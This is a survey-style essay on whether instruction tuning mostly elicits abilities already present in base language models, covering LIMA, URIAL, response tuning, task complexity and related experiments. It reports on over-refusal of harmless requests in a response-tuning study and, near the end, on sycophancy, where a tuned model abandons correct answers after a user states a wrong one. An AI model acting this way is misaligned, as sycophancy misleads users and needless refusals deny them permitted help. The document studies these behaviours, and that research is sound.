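Zhou and colleagues tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens) without reinforcement learning. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but responses in a uniform style, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were short, used the first person or referred to other answers.

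Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts.

| Compared with | LIMA's response was better or equally good |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |

These figures include ties, so they make LIMA look closer to the other models than a win rate would. The workers preferred GPT-4's response 57% of the time. When GPT-4 was the judge, it preferred LIMA's response only 19% of the time. The models were also built on different base models, so the comparison mixes the effects of tuning and pretraining.

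A fifth comparison avoids the second problem. The researchers tuned the same LLaMA 65B on the 52,000 machine-generated examples of the Alpaca dataset, and the workers tended to prefer LIMA. The two datasets differ in quality as well as size, but another experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter model, separated these factors. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve ChatGPT's ratings of the responses, while filtering the examples for quality and style raised them by half a point on a six-point scale.

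The test prompts were fairly similar to the training prompts. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. They had split into two groups to keep training and test prompts apart, but they acknowledge significant contact between the groups. Of the 50 test prompts they examined closely, 43 had a training example with a related format. LIMA met the requirements of 44 of the 50. It failed on 4 of 20 prompts of a kind missing from the training data, a somewhat higher rate, though the sample is tiny. As with InstructGPT, the ratings also partly reflect what people like rather than what the model can do.

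The dialogue experiment is better evidence for the hypothesis. LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and in ten test conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the training data and tuned the base model again, it failed on only 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations are probably too few to teach a model to keep track of a discussion, so LIMA must have learned most of that in pretraining.

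### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

LIMA's results are indirect evidence, since they don't show what tuning changed. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for the changes directly in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer a request. Then, for each token of the answer, they gave the base model the request and the preceding tokens, and checked how high it ranked the tuned model's choice. The results below are for Llama-2 7B and its chat version, averaged over 1,000 requests.

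| Base model's ranking of the tuned model's token | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| First | 77.7% |
| Second or third | 14.5% |
| Fourth or lower | 7.8% |

Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The tokens in the last row mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and the start of "Remember". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the name of the breed and most of the facts about its size were already the base model's first choice. The two models also differed most at the beginning of an answer and less as it went on. We would expect this pattern if tuning elicits an existing ability.

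However, the base model in this test always continues text written by the tuned model, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. A small share of tokens can also matter a great deal. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them might determine whether a solution uses the right method. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) make this point with chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and to what, could still be very hard.

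### A prompt in place of tuning

If tuning mainly changes style, a prompt might supply the style instead. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, that stays the same for every request. It describes a helpful and honest assistant and then gives three example requests with answers. In the answers, the assistant refuses to help torture a friend who stole money, advises a detective on questioning a suspect, and lists types of renewable energy. The answers are polite and well structured, with numbered lists where useful.

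GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, and ChatGPT rated their safety. The table gives the average of all six ratings. For the second column, the prompt contained only the request and headings marking where the question and answer begin.

| Base model | Headings only | URIAL prompt | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
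| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With this prompt, two of the three base models scored higher than versions that their developers had tuned. The three fixed examples also worked better than examples chosen for their similarity to each request, with which Llama-2 7B averaged 3.72. Lin and colleagues conclude that style matters more than relevance. But more than half of the difference in average score comes from the safety rating, and the URIAL prompt includes an example of a refusal. The difference in helpfulness is small, with 4.22 for the fixed examples and 3.98 for the similar ones.

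*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later found less favourable results using the same prompt with a wider range of base models on MT-Bench, which follows each request with a second one. On the first request the base models did fairly well, but only Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B, both from the original study, matched their official tuned versions. On the second request the base models did much worse than the tuned ones. The researchers suspect this is because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation, which would fit LIMA's improvement after training on 30 dialogues. Lin and colleagues themselves caution that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

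### Training on responses alone

LIMA and URIAL both pair requests with responses, so a model could still learn from the pairs how a response should relate to a request. Hewitt and colleagues removed this possibility with *response tuning*, which replaces each request *x* with an empty string. The model learns only $p(y)$, how probable a response *y* is in general, instead of $p(y\mid x)$, how probable it is as a response to *x*. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Hewitt recalls expecting this to produce a nonsense model.

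Llama-2 7B and OLMo 7B, tuned on LIMA's responses alone, won 43.3% and 43.7% of comparisons against the same models tuned on LIMA's full examples. The untuned models won 2.4% and 4.7%. A language model judged the answers to a standard set of requests, with a correction for length. On the Bradley-Terry scale, response tuning took Llama-2 about 93% of the way from the base model to the instruction-tuned one.

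Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways in which information about the requests might have leaked in. The model might have inferred what to do from the format's speaker labels, user and assistant, but its win rate was still 41.8% with the neutral labels A and B. About a tenth of LIMA's responses begin by restating the request, but OLMo's result hardly changed when the researchers rewrote those responses to remove the restatement.

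They propose that a base model can already match responses to requests, but gives all good responses a low probability. To test this, they compared the probability the model gave to a request's own response with the probability it gave to a response written for a different request. Untuned Llama-2 gave the correct response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. (Some of the errors probably reflect length, since longer texts generally have lower probabilities.) So if training makes assistant-like responses more likely in general, the model can pick a relevant one using what it already knows. This also fits Chatterjee and colleagues' finding that training on prompts alone often improves instruction following. Neither kind of training shows the model which response goes with which request.

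In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2025) separately tested response tuning on four newer base models and three datasets. Three students rated answers to 805 requests. They judged 1% to 6% of the untuned models' answers acceptable, compared with 81% to 97% for the response-tuned models and 86% to 99% for the instruction-tuned models.

Pairing requests with responses mattered more when a request had exact requirements. An and colleagues used a benchmark that splits each request into requirements and counts how many the answer meets. Llama-3.1 8B met 36% of the requirements untuned, 69% after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning. In one case, the user wanted keywords in brackets after each question, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put them before the questions and used commas. Across the four models, response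 tuning still produced about 80% to 90% of the improvement that instruction tuning did.

The same study added refusals to the training responses without the harmful requests that had prompted them, so the model had to recognize for itself which requests to refuse. With 500 refusals added to responses from LIMA, Llama-3.1 8B refused 85% of harmful requests, up from 38%, but it also refused 29% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 12%. The smallest model, Gemma-2 2B, went only from 24% to 25% on harmful requests, while normal training on paired requests and responses brought it to 69%. Learning when to refuse from responses alone therefore depends much more on the base model than learning ordinary helpfulness does.

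The training text doesn't have to consist of responses. An and colleagues also tuned Llama-3.1 8B on 1,000 news excerpts, which GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendly, conversational tone. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers 3.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model and 3.70 for the model tuned on LIMA's responses.

### Training on poems, recipes or chess

Response tuning still teaches a model what a wide range of good responses looks like. Hewitt and colleagues therefore trained models on pairs from a single narrow task, whose responses have the wrong form for almost any other request. The table gives these models' win rates against the same base model tuned on LIMA.

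| Training data | Llama-2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poetry, but its table of results gives that figure for mathematics. With either figure, a model trained only to write poems from their titles won almost ten times as often as the base model. This model answered in prose when asked how the US states got their names. The mathematics model also answered most requests normally, but it often added four hash signs and a number at the end, as the solutions in its training data do. It fully adopted the style of those solutions only when a request resembled a school mathematics problem.

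Chess was the exception, as the model replied to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because nearly all chess games start with one of a few moves, which makes the opening very easy to learn. Another possible reason is that the chess prompts contained only the players' ratings. The other four tasks paired a question, a title or a request in ordinary language with a relevant response, so they could still teach the model to respond to its prompt.

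A model with a 23% win rate against a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 1,000 examples is far from a good assistant. But the result means that a company that tunes a base model to do one job may end up with a general chatbot, and Hewitt and colleagues advise testing it for safety as one.

### Three rules in place of training

Since such different kinds of training had similar effects, Hewitt and colleagues suspected that the necessary change to a base model is simple. To test this, they wrote one by hand. Their adapter gives every token *w* a score *r*, and the program multiplies the base model's probability by $e^{r}$:

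$$p(w\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,e^{r(w,x)}$$

Here *x* is the text so far, and *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The formula has the same form as the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with handwritten scores in place of a learned reward. Suppose the base model gives a 50% probability to the angle bracket that would start another user's turn, and 5% to "The". A score of −4 multiplies the bracket's probability by 0.018, which leaves 0.9% before rescaling. "The" is then more than five times as likely as the bracket, so the model starts to answer.

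| Rule | Score | Effect on relative probability | Win rate without this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the end-of-response token more likely as the response grows | +0.06 for each token written | 20 times as likely after 50 tokens, 400 times after 100 | 10.4% |
| Change 15 tokens by a fixed amount | From −6 to +1 | From 400 times less likely to 2.7 times as likely | 16.3% |
| Make tokens less likely once the response has used them | −1.5 | 4.5 times less likely | 14.3% |

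With all three rules, Llama-2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, about as many as after the best narrow training. Each rule corrects a habit of the base model. The first is needed because base models rarely stop in time. The second lowers the probability of the symbols that mark turns, which base models tend to copy, and of words such as "I" and "should", which often begin their refusals or hedges. It also slightly raises the probability of list markers, new lines and exclamation marks. The third penalises repetition, because the model often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then kept rephrasing it. In the code printed with the paper, the penalty also covers the words of the request, so it probably discourages the model from repeating the question too.

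None of the rules contains information about how to answer a particular request. If the model responds to a question about kickball by explaining kickball, that ability must come from the base model. This makes the adapter the clearest evidence that pretraining alone can teach a model to relate responses to requests. However, the answers are often poor. When asked how the states got their names, the model described the size and population of the United States. Hewitt also doubts that narrow training teaches a model these particular rules, which only prove that a simple change can be enough.

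### Why harder skills are a separate question

These experiments are strong evidence that instruction tuning mostly elicits a base model's existing ability to follow ordinary instructions. They tested how little tuning is enough to do that, so they can't show what a large amount of tuning adds. A thousand examples, or a thousand responses without requests, are unlikely to teach a model a difficult skill.

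In An and colleagues' response-tuning experiments, all 24 tuned models scored lower than their base models on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, whether or not the training data included instructions. Tuning on chain-of-thought data greatly improved LLaMA 13B's score in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, but because none of An and colleagues' models improved, their experiments do not show whether that gain came from elicitation or teaching.

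A fixed change to a few probabilities can make a model answer instead of asking another question, because the same change helps with almost every request. Such a change is probably less useful for hard problems. The right next step in a proof depends on the proof, so a rule that ignores the problem can't select it unless the base model already ranks it near the top. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test their adapter on mathematics or programming benchmarks, so later attempts to measure the superficial alignment hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers are a better test of it for these skills.

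### Instructions in the pretraining text

A simpler explanation for all of these results could be that the base models had already had some instruction tuning during pretraining. Web pages now contain many conversations with chatbots, and some developers deliberately add instruction data to the last part of pretraining. A little more training, or a good prompt, may then only bring out instruction following that the model had already learned. Hewitt and colleagues call this a critical question for interpreting their results, and they have no guarantee that Llama-2's pretraining was free of such data.

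This is why they repeated their training experiments on OLMo 7B, whose developers didn't intentionally include any instruction data in its pretraining. OLMo responded to this training about as well as Llama-2 did (see the win rates above). An and colleagues also response-tuned an OLMo model, which then won 37% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version and refused 68% of harmful requests, compared with 97% for the instruction-tuned version. So deliberately added instruction data isn't necessary for the effect, though these are only two sets of experiments on one family of models.

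Chatbot transcripts that entered the data by accident are harder to rule out as an explanation, but GPT-3 is some evidence against it. GPT-3 could follow instructions inside a simple question-and-answer template, and Fu and colleagues date the main part of its web text to between 2016 and 2019, years before ChatGPT.

Both models' pretraining data may have included ordinary questions and answers written by people. An and colleagues think these are a likely source of the ability, since pretraining data commonly includes Stack Exchange threads, where a relevant response follows a request. If they are right, pretraining included a kind of instruction data, and far more of it than LIMA's 1,000 examples. That would still support the claim that the ability comes from pretraining, but next-token prediction would produce it only if the text included such exchanges. Neither group ran a direct test,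 which would be to pretrain one model on text with the questions and answers removed and another on the full text, and then tune both on responses alone.

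## How much of the tuned model's ability the base model already had

Whether a base model counts as already having an ability depends on how much help it is allowed. Given only a question and one attempt, it can do very little. Unlimited further training would let it do almost anything, but the same is true of an untrained network. A useful definition must therefore limit the help, for instance to a certain number of examples, trainable weights or bits of information.

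The superficial alignment hypothesis does not include such a limit, and researchers have since chosen different ones. Most of their experiments use tasks with checkable answers, so the researchers can measure skill as well as style.

### Power laws in tuning examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, varied the number of examples. They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on mathematics, programming, instruction following and *multi-hop* questions, which require combining two facts. They then tested the models without examples in the prompt. Scores followed a power law,

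$$P=aD^{1/b}$$

where *P* is the score in percent, *D* is the number of tuning examples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task. Doubling the data multiplies the score by $2^{1/b}$. The table applies their constants for Llama-3 8B.

| Task | *b* | Score at 100 examples | Score at the largest training set | Relative gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.66 | 35.5 | 62.4 (7,500 examples) | 9.5% |
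| Multi-hop questions | 7.77 | 20.9 | 31.9 (2,700) | 9.3% |
| Instruction following | 11.90 | 45.7 | 63.5 (5,000) | 6.0% |
| Programming | 23.43 | 33.0 | 40.2 (10,000) | 3.0% |

A hundred examples are not enough to get the best score on any of these tasks. But the curves don't show whether the later examples taught the model anything new, because scores could also rise smoothly if tuning made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. The law can't hold indefinitely, since the mathematics curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

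To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes. Format errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. This is good evidence that the later examples did more than teach format. The researchers also found that the total number of mathematics mistakes correlated slightly more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors (r² of 0.98 against 0.93). That is much weaker evidence, because each correlation for Llama-3 8B is based on four models. Reasoning errors were also counted only in wrong answers, so they would tend to fall with the total anyway.

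Llama-3 8B solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems after tuning on LIMA's 1,000 general examples, and 46.5% when tuned instead on 1,000 GSM8K examples. But when GPT-4o compared the two versions' responses to those problems, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's 0.24% of the time. Preference ratings, the main evidence for LIMA, can evidently fail to reflect a threefold difference in accuracy.

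### Facts from after pretraining

Raghavendra and colleagues tested knowledge with questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends. Each event had a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a multi-hop question, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version tuned on multi-hop questions that contained no recent news. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to direct questions, then to multi-hop questions.

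| How the model got the news | Base model | Model tuned on multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 / 12 | 32 / 27 |
| Further training on the events | 65 / 37 | 81 / 55 |
| The relevant event in the prompt | 49 / 34 | 86 / 71 |

The middle row is a counterexample to the claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The direct questions were also the training questions, so these scores measure memorization, but the memorized facts were new. However, the tuned model's 32% without any news suggests that some answers were guessable or that some events were in the pretraining data. A hundred facts don't contradict LIMA's weaker claim that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

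The bottom row is more informative about skill, because both models were given the relevant event. The tuned model answered 71% of the multi-hop questions and the base model 34%. When the base model was tuned on LIMA instead, it answered 48%, so general instruction tuning can account for 14 of the 37 points. Practice with multi-hop questions accounts for the other 23, but it may have either taught the model to combine facts or made it do so more consistently.

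### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, limited where in the network tuning could make changes. A language model's main layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. A final output layer, *W*, turns *h* into a score for each possible next token. They kept the main layers of Llama-2 fixed and trained only an adjustment to the output layer, so that the scores became

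$$(W+\Delta W)\,h$$

The researchers trained a new output layer to reproduce the token probabilities of Llama-2-Chat, the official tuned version, because training on other data might have added knowledge that Llama-2-Chat didn't have. Changing the output layer can change which words the model prefers, but not how it combines information from the text. The researchers call what this layer can learn *superficial knowledge*.

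The table gives scores in percent for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. URIAL is Lin and colleagues' fixed prompt for base models, which includes three example answers.

| Version of Llama-2 | GSM8K, 7B / 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 / 6.6 | 34 / 23 |
| Base model with URIAL prompt | 4.9 / 17.7 | 41 / 50 |
| Base model tuned on LIMA | 5.8 / 11.4 | 42 / 51 |
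| Base model with new output layer | 14.0 / 22.6 | 66 / 55 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 23.0 / 32.4 | 68 / 71 |

On average, the new output layer recovered 58% of the improvement on GSM8K and 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA. It recovered all of the improvement on tests of toxic and unsafe responses. The base and tuned models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a response, where the new output layer removed almost all of the difference. Later tokens were harder to match. Lin and colleagues compared models token by token and also found that changes were concentrated at the start.

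One problem in the study asks for the cost of three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it calculated the three costs correctly but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Llama-2-Chat got the right answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that the new output layer supplied the step-by-step structure, while reliable calculation depends on changes deeper in the network. One example only illustrates this conclusion, but the remaining gap of 9 to 10 points on GSM8K supports it.

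However, a change to the output layer isn't necessarily small. In Llama-2 7B, this layer has about 131 million weights (4,096 for each of 32,000 tokens), which could store a lot of information. A much smaller change one layer earlier would count as deep under this definition.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) limit the amount of information instead. Suppose someone wants to send a friend a program that solves school mathematics problems. A program for an ordinary computer would have to handle English, plan the solution and calculate, so it would probably be very long. If the friend already has a base model, a short program that gives the model a few solved examples may be enough.

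The *task complexity* of a task *T* at a score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with access to the model:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks need a long program without the base model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the best score they could get at each program length, without setting a cutoff for what counts as short.

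They built three kinds of program. The first contains a prompt with examples, the second contains training examples and tunes the model on them before answering, and the third contains newly trained weights. Ordinary Python libraries don't count towards a program's length. They compressed the examples using the model itself, so a token the model assigns a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits.

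The program with training examples works like a scheme that Donoway and colleagues describe, in which two people start with identical copies of a model. The sender uses the model's predictions to compress an answer, and the receiver uses the same predictions to recover it. Both then train on the answer, so their models stay identical. Unlike excess description length, program length includes the bits needed to encode the answers even with the final model. Many of those bits only specify an arbitrary choice of words, so program length tends to overstate how much the model learned.

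The base models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. Most experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before mid-training. Without help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. If this program uses a prompt, as most of the shortest ones do, about 3,700 bits are Python code and the compressed prompt takes up only about 80 bytes. A prompt that short can't contain much mathematics, so nearly all of the ability behind the 72.2% must have come from the base model.

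A 151-kilobyte program, more than 270 times as long as the 545-byte one, raised the score by another 6.2 points to 78.4%. Even the longest programs scored only slightly higher.

Similarly, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the models needed programs of slightly over 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores.

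SmolLM3 is an exception to the pattern of small additions, because its GSM8K score kept rising until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. The model's 3 billion weights take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a program of that length can replace all of them. A high score at that length therefore doesn't show that the ability came from the base model.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also repeated the measurements before pretraining and after post-training. With untrained weights, the best program for Olmo 3 7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pretraining, so the researchers' training data alone couldn't produce the skill. After post-training, lengthening the programs beyond about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved the scores. The researchers interpret this as evidence that post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach, but they note that Olmo's developers had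 included GSM8K and IFEval training data in post-training.

SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K also rose after post-training, from 58.4% to 82.8%. No program had raised the pretrained model's score that high, even with full tuning on 395,000 mathematics examples. This looks more like teaching, but it isn't clear which stage was responsible. The researchers count only the first stage of training as pretraining, so the difference also includes mid-training on 3.2 trillion tokens, far more than the 37.5 billion used in post-training.

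The main experiments cover only school mathematics, English-to-French translation and instructions with simple rules. An additional comparison includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. The study doesn't test programming, competition mathematics or long tasks with tools, where models might learn more from post-training. Task complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so every result is an upper limit. Finding a short program can show that an ability is easy to elicit, but failing to find one doesn't show that the ability is absent.

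### How many weights have to change

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited the number of trainable weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the gain from full tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic curve, which rises in an S shape and levels off, fits the relationship between the number of weights trained and the share of the gain recovered. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model families and sizes, as well as for reasoning models and when models used more computation to answer.

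These numbers can be converted to bytes and compared with program length. At 16 bits per weight, 100 weights hold 200 bytes and 10,000 hold 20 kilobytes. Both are far smaller than Llama-2's output layer, yet training that few weights inside the network recovered much of the benefit of full tuning.

The 95% is a share of the improvement from full tuning on the task. If full tuning mostly elicited an existing ability, then recovering 95% of that improvement doesn't show how much longer or better training could teach the model. When a task does require new information, the number of trainable weights can also limit learning. *Bits That Count* estimates how much predictive information a set of trainable weights can absorb, and uses this to predict when training a small add-on to a model will do worse than training the whole model.

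Whether a small change is enough depends on the starting model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 written-out solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 brought out substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved little or got worse, even though their loss on new examples fell. We would expect this if the examples brought out an ability that only the larger model had. But all three models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show that the ability came from pretraining.

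### Tuned models against base models with examples

Another approach is to give the base model solved examples in its prompt and see whether it can do the same tasks as the tuned model. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* to study *emergent abilities*, which appear in large models but not in smaller ones. They ran 20 models on 22 tasks, including 14 that earlier researchers had called emergent.

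Without tuning or examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 showed only two clear emergent abilities, involving the grammar of nonsense words and knowledge of Hindu mythology, and neither requires much reasoning. Lu and colleagues also compared GPT-J, an untuned model given five examples in its prompt, with Flan-T5-large, a much smaller tuned model given none. On 16 of 21 tasks, either both models did markedly better than chance or neither did.

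They propose, based on this overlap, that instruction tuning works through *implicit in-context learning*. In their account, the tuned model converts an instruction into whatever internal form solved examples produce, then uses the same mechanism. The experiment doesn't examine that mechanism, and the overlap is weak evidence for it. Two models that each solved a random half of the 21 tasks would agree on 10 or 11 of them on average, and on more if some tasks were easier for every model.

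Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) made a closer comparison in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* by running the tuning themselves, 90 times in all. They tuned two sizes of LLaMA-2 and one of Mistral on 37 tasks from the FLAN collection. The tuned models' scores correlated significantly across tasks with those of their own base models given examples. On six BIG-bench tasks unlike the tuning data, the base models given examples could solve everything that the tuned models could.

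The similarity persisted when the researchers made the tasks harder. Both kinds of model performed poorly on prompts translated into Scottish Gaelic, and both scored lower when the researchers replaced helpful labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2". Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limits tuned models in much the same way as it limits base models, though the tuning data also has some influence.

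A correlation can't establish such a limit, however. If a base model scores 20, 40 and 60 on three tasks and tuning adds 20 points to each, the scores correlate perfectly even though the tuned model is better at all three. The result on the six BIG-bench tasks is more relevant, but the sample is small, and the models were tuned on conventional language tasks, so it doesn't show what the base models could have learned from extensive training on mathematics or programming. Both studies also argue that their findings make existential risk from language models less likely. That claim goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from models from 2023 or earlier that were trained without reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

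The two studies also treat few-shot prompting differently from most work on elicitation. Lu and colleagues regard examples in a prompt as a kind of training, so they say a model that succeeds only with examples doesn't "inherently" have the ability. Elicitation researchers usually count the same success as evidence that the base model already had the ability. For tasks like GSM8K, the short programs support the second view, because a few examples add little information.

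### Attention heads before and after tuning

All of these measurements treat the model largely as a black box. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) instead looked inside the model for the components that make it give up a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. They studied *attention heads*, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them.

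The experiment used science questions that the instruction-tuned model answered correctly unless the user suggested a wrong option. Each test ran the model with the wrong opinion in the prompt, but replaced the output of one attention head with its output from a run without the opinion. If this moved the model back towards the correct answer, that head had helped to carry the opinion's influence. Recovery was scored from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

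Attention heads in the earlier layers, called *opinion heads*, carry the user's stated answer, and *answer retrieval heads* in the later layers select the model's answer. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

The researchers then repeated the analysis on the base model. It has no built-in convention for who "I" refers to, so they changed the opinion to a bare statement, such as "The answer is (B)", and retested the tuned model with the same wording. The two models shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads, whereas two random sets of ten from the earlier layers would usually share none. They also shared nine of their ten strongest answer retrieval heads.

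Tuning left the answer retrieval heads almost unchanged, with an average effect of about 0.12 in both models. But the tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, up from 0.051 in the base model. This probably overstates the change, because picking the heads that are strongest after tuning favours those that happened to increase. Across all the earlier heads, the fitted slope of tuned effects against base effects was 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase.

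So tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had created. Such a mechanism would help a base model predict text, since a document that states "The answer is (B)" will usually give the same answer again later. This fits the earlier finding that RLHF can amplify sycophancy. But the comparison covers one pair of models and one simple behaviour, and a mechanism for repeating a stated answer is weak evidence about where skill at mathematics comes from.

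### Whether the results conflict

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a small amount of training. Raghavendra and colleagues call the superficial alignment hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification" because scores kept rising over thousands of examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend it, though they use similar amounts of data. Their 395,000 mathematics examples compress to about 30 million bits, or 76 bits each. At that rate, the 7,500 examples that raised Llama-3 8B's score to 62.4% would compress to about 70 kilobytes. The real figure is probably higher, since the larger set compresses unusually well because it contains many rewordings of the same problems. Even so, a gain that is large for a user can come from a tiny amount of information compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

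The output-layer study can treat part of the skill at GSM8K as deep without contradicting the short-program results, because it measures where the changes have to be rather than how much information they contain. A small change in the middle layers could improve a model's arithmetic and still be impossible to reproduce in the output layer. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate.

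Bigoulaeva and colleagues' result is also compatible with the power laws, because they asked which tasks a model can do better than chance. A model that improves from 35.5% to 62.4% on GSM8K could already do the task by that standard, so the improvement wouldn't count as a new ability.

The new facts are harder to reconcile with a definition based on information. Telling a model who had the most-streamed song of 2023 might take a few dozen bits, far less than the 545-byte program, but a model trained before 2023 didn't already know it. So a small amount of information doesn't prove elicitation. It is better evidence when the test problems differ from the examples, as on GSM8K, because then a few examples can't contain the answers. Needing many examples doesn't prove teaching either, since ordinary tuning may be an inefficient way to bring out an existing ability.

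Program length also doesn't measure computation. A short program can contain the rules of chess and a procedure for learning by self-play, and with enough games it could turn an untrained network into a strong player. That skill would be new to the network. Vergara-Browne and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that a task be complex without the base model, but they acknowledge that they can't measure this for real tasks. A model that practises mathematics against an automatic checker could also gain a great deal from a short program, so program length alone can't settle the dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills.

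## What instruction tuning takes away

Instruction tuning can make a model worse at things its base model did well. InstructGPT was an early example. It scored lower than its base model on translation and reading comprehension, a drop called an alignment tax. Tuned models also tend to give less varied answers to the same request. In both cases, the ability may be lost, or it may only be harder to reach, and a different prompt or a little more training would bring it back.

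### Why training concentrates probability

Suppose a base model calls a fair coin heads half the time. Someone who sees only one answer can't tell whether the model's answers are balanced, so a reward for single answers can't encourage balance. If the model says heads with probability *p*, and the two answers earn rewards $r_H$ and $r_T$, its average reward is

$$p\,r_H+(1-p)\,r_T$$

This is linear in *p*, so if heads scores even slightly higher, the best policy is to say heads every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. The KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, only opposes this pressure.

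With the penalty, the ideal result multiplies the odds of heads by $e^{(r_H-r_T)/\beta}$. The table uses InstructGPT's penalty weight, $\beta=0.02$, and the Bradley-Terry formula for turning preferences into rewards.

| How often labelers prefer heads | Reward advantage of heads | Heads after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50.9% | 0.035 | 85% |
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 99.3% |

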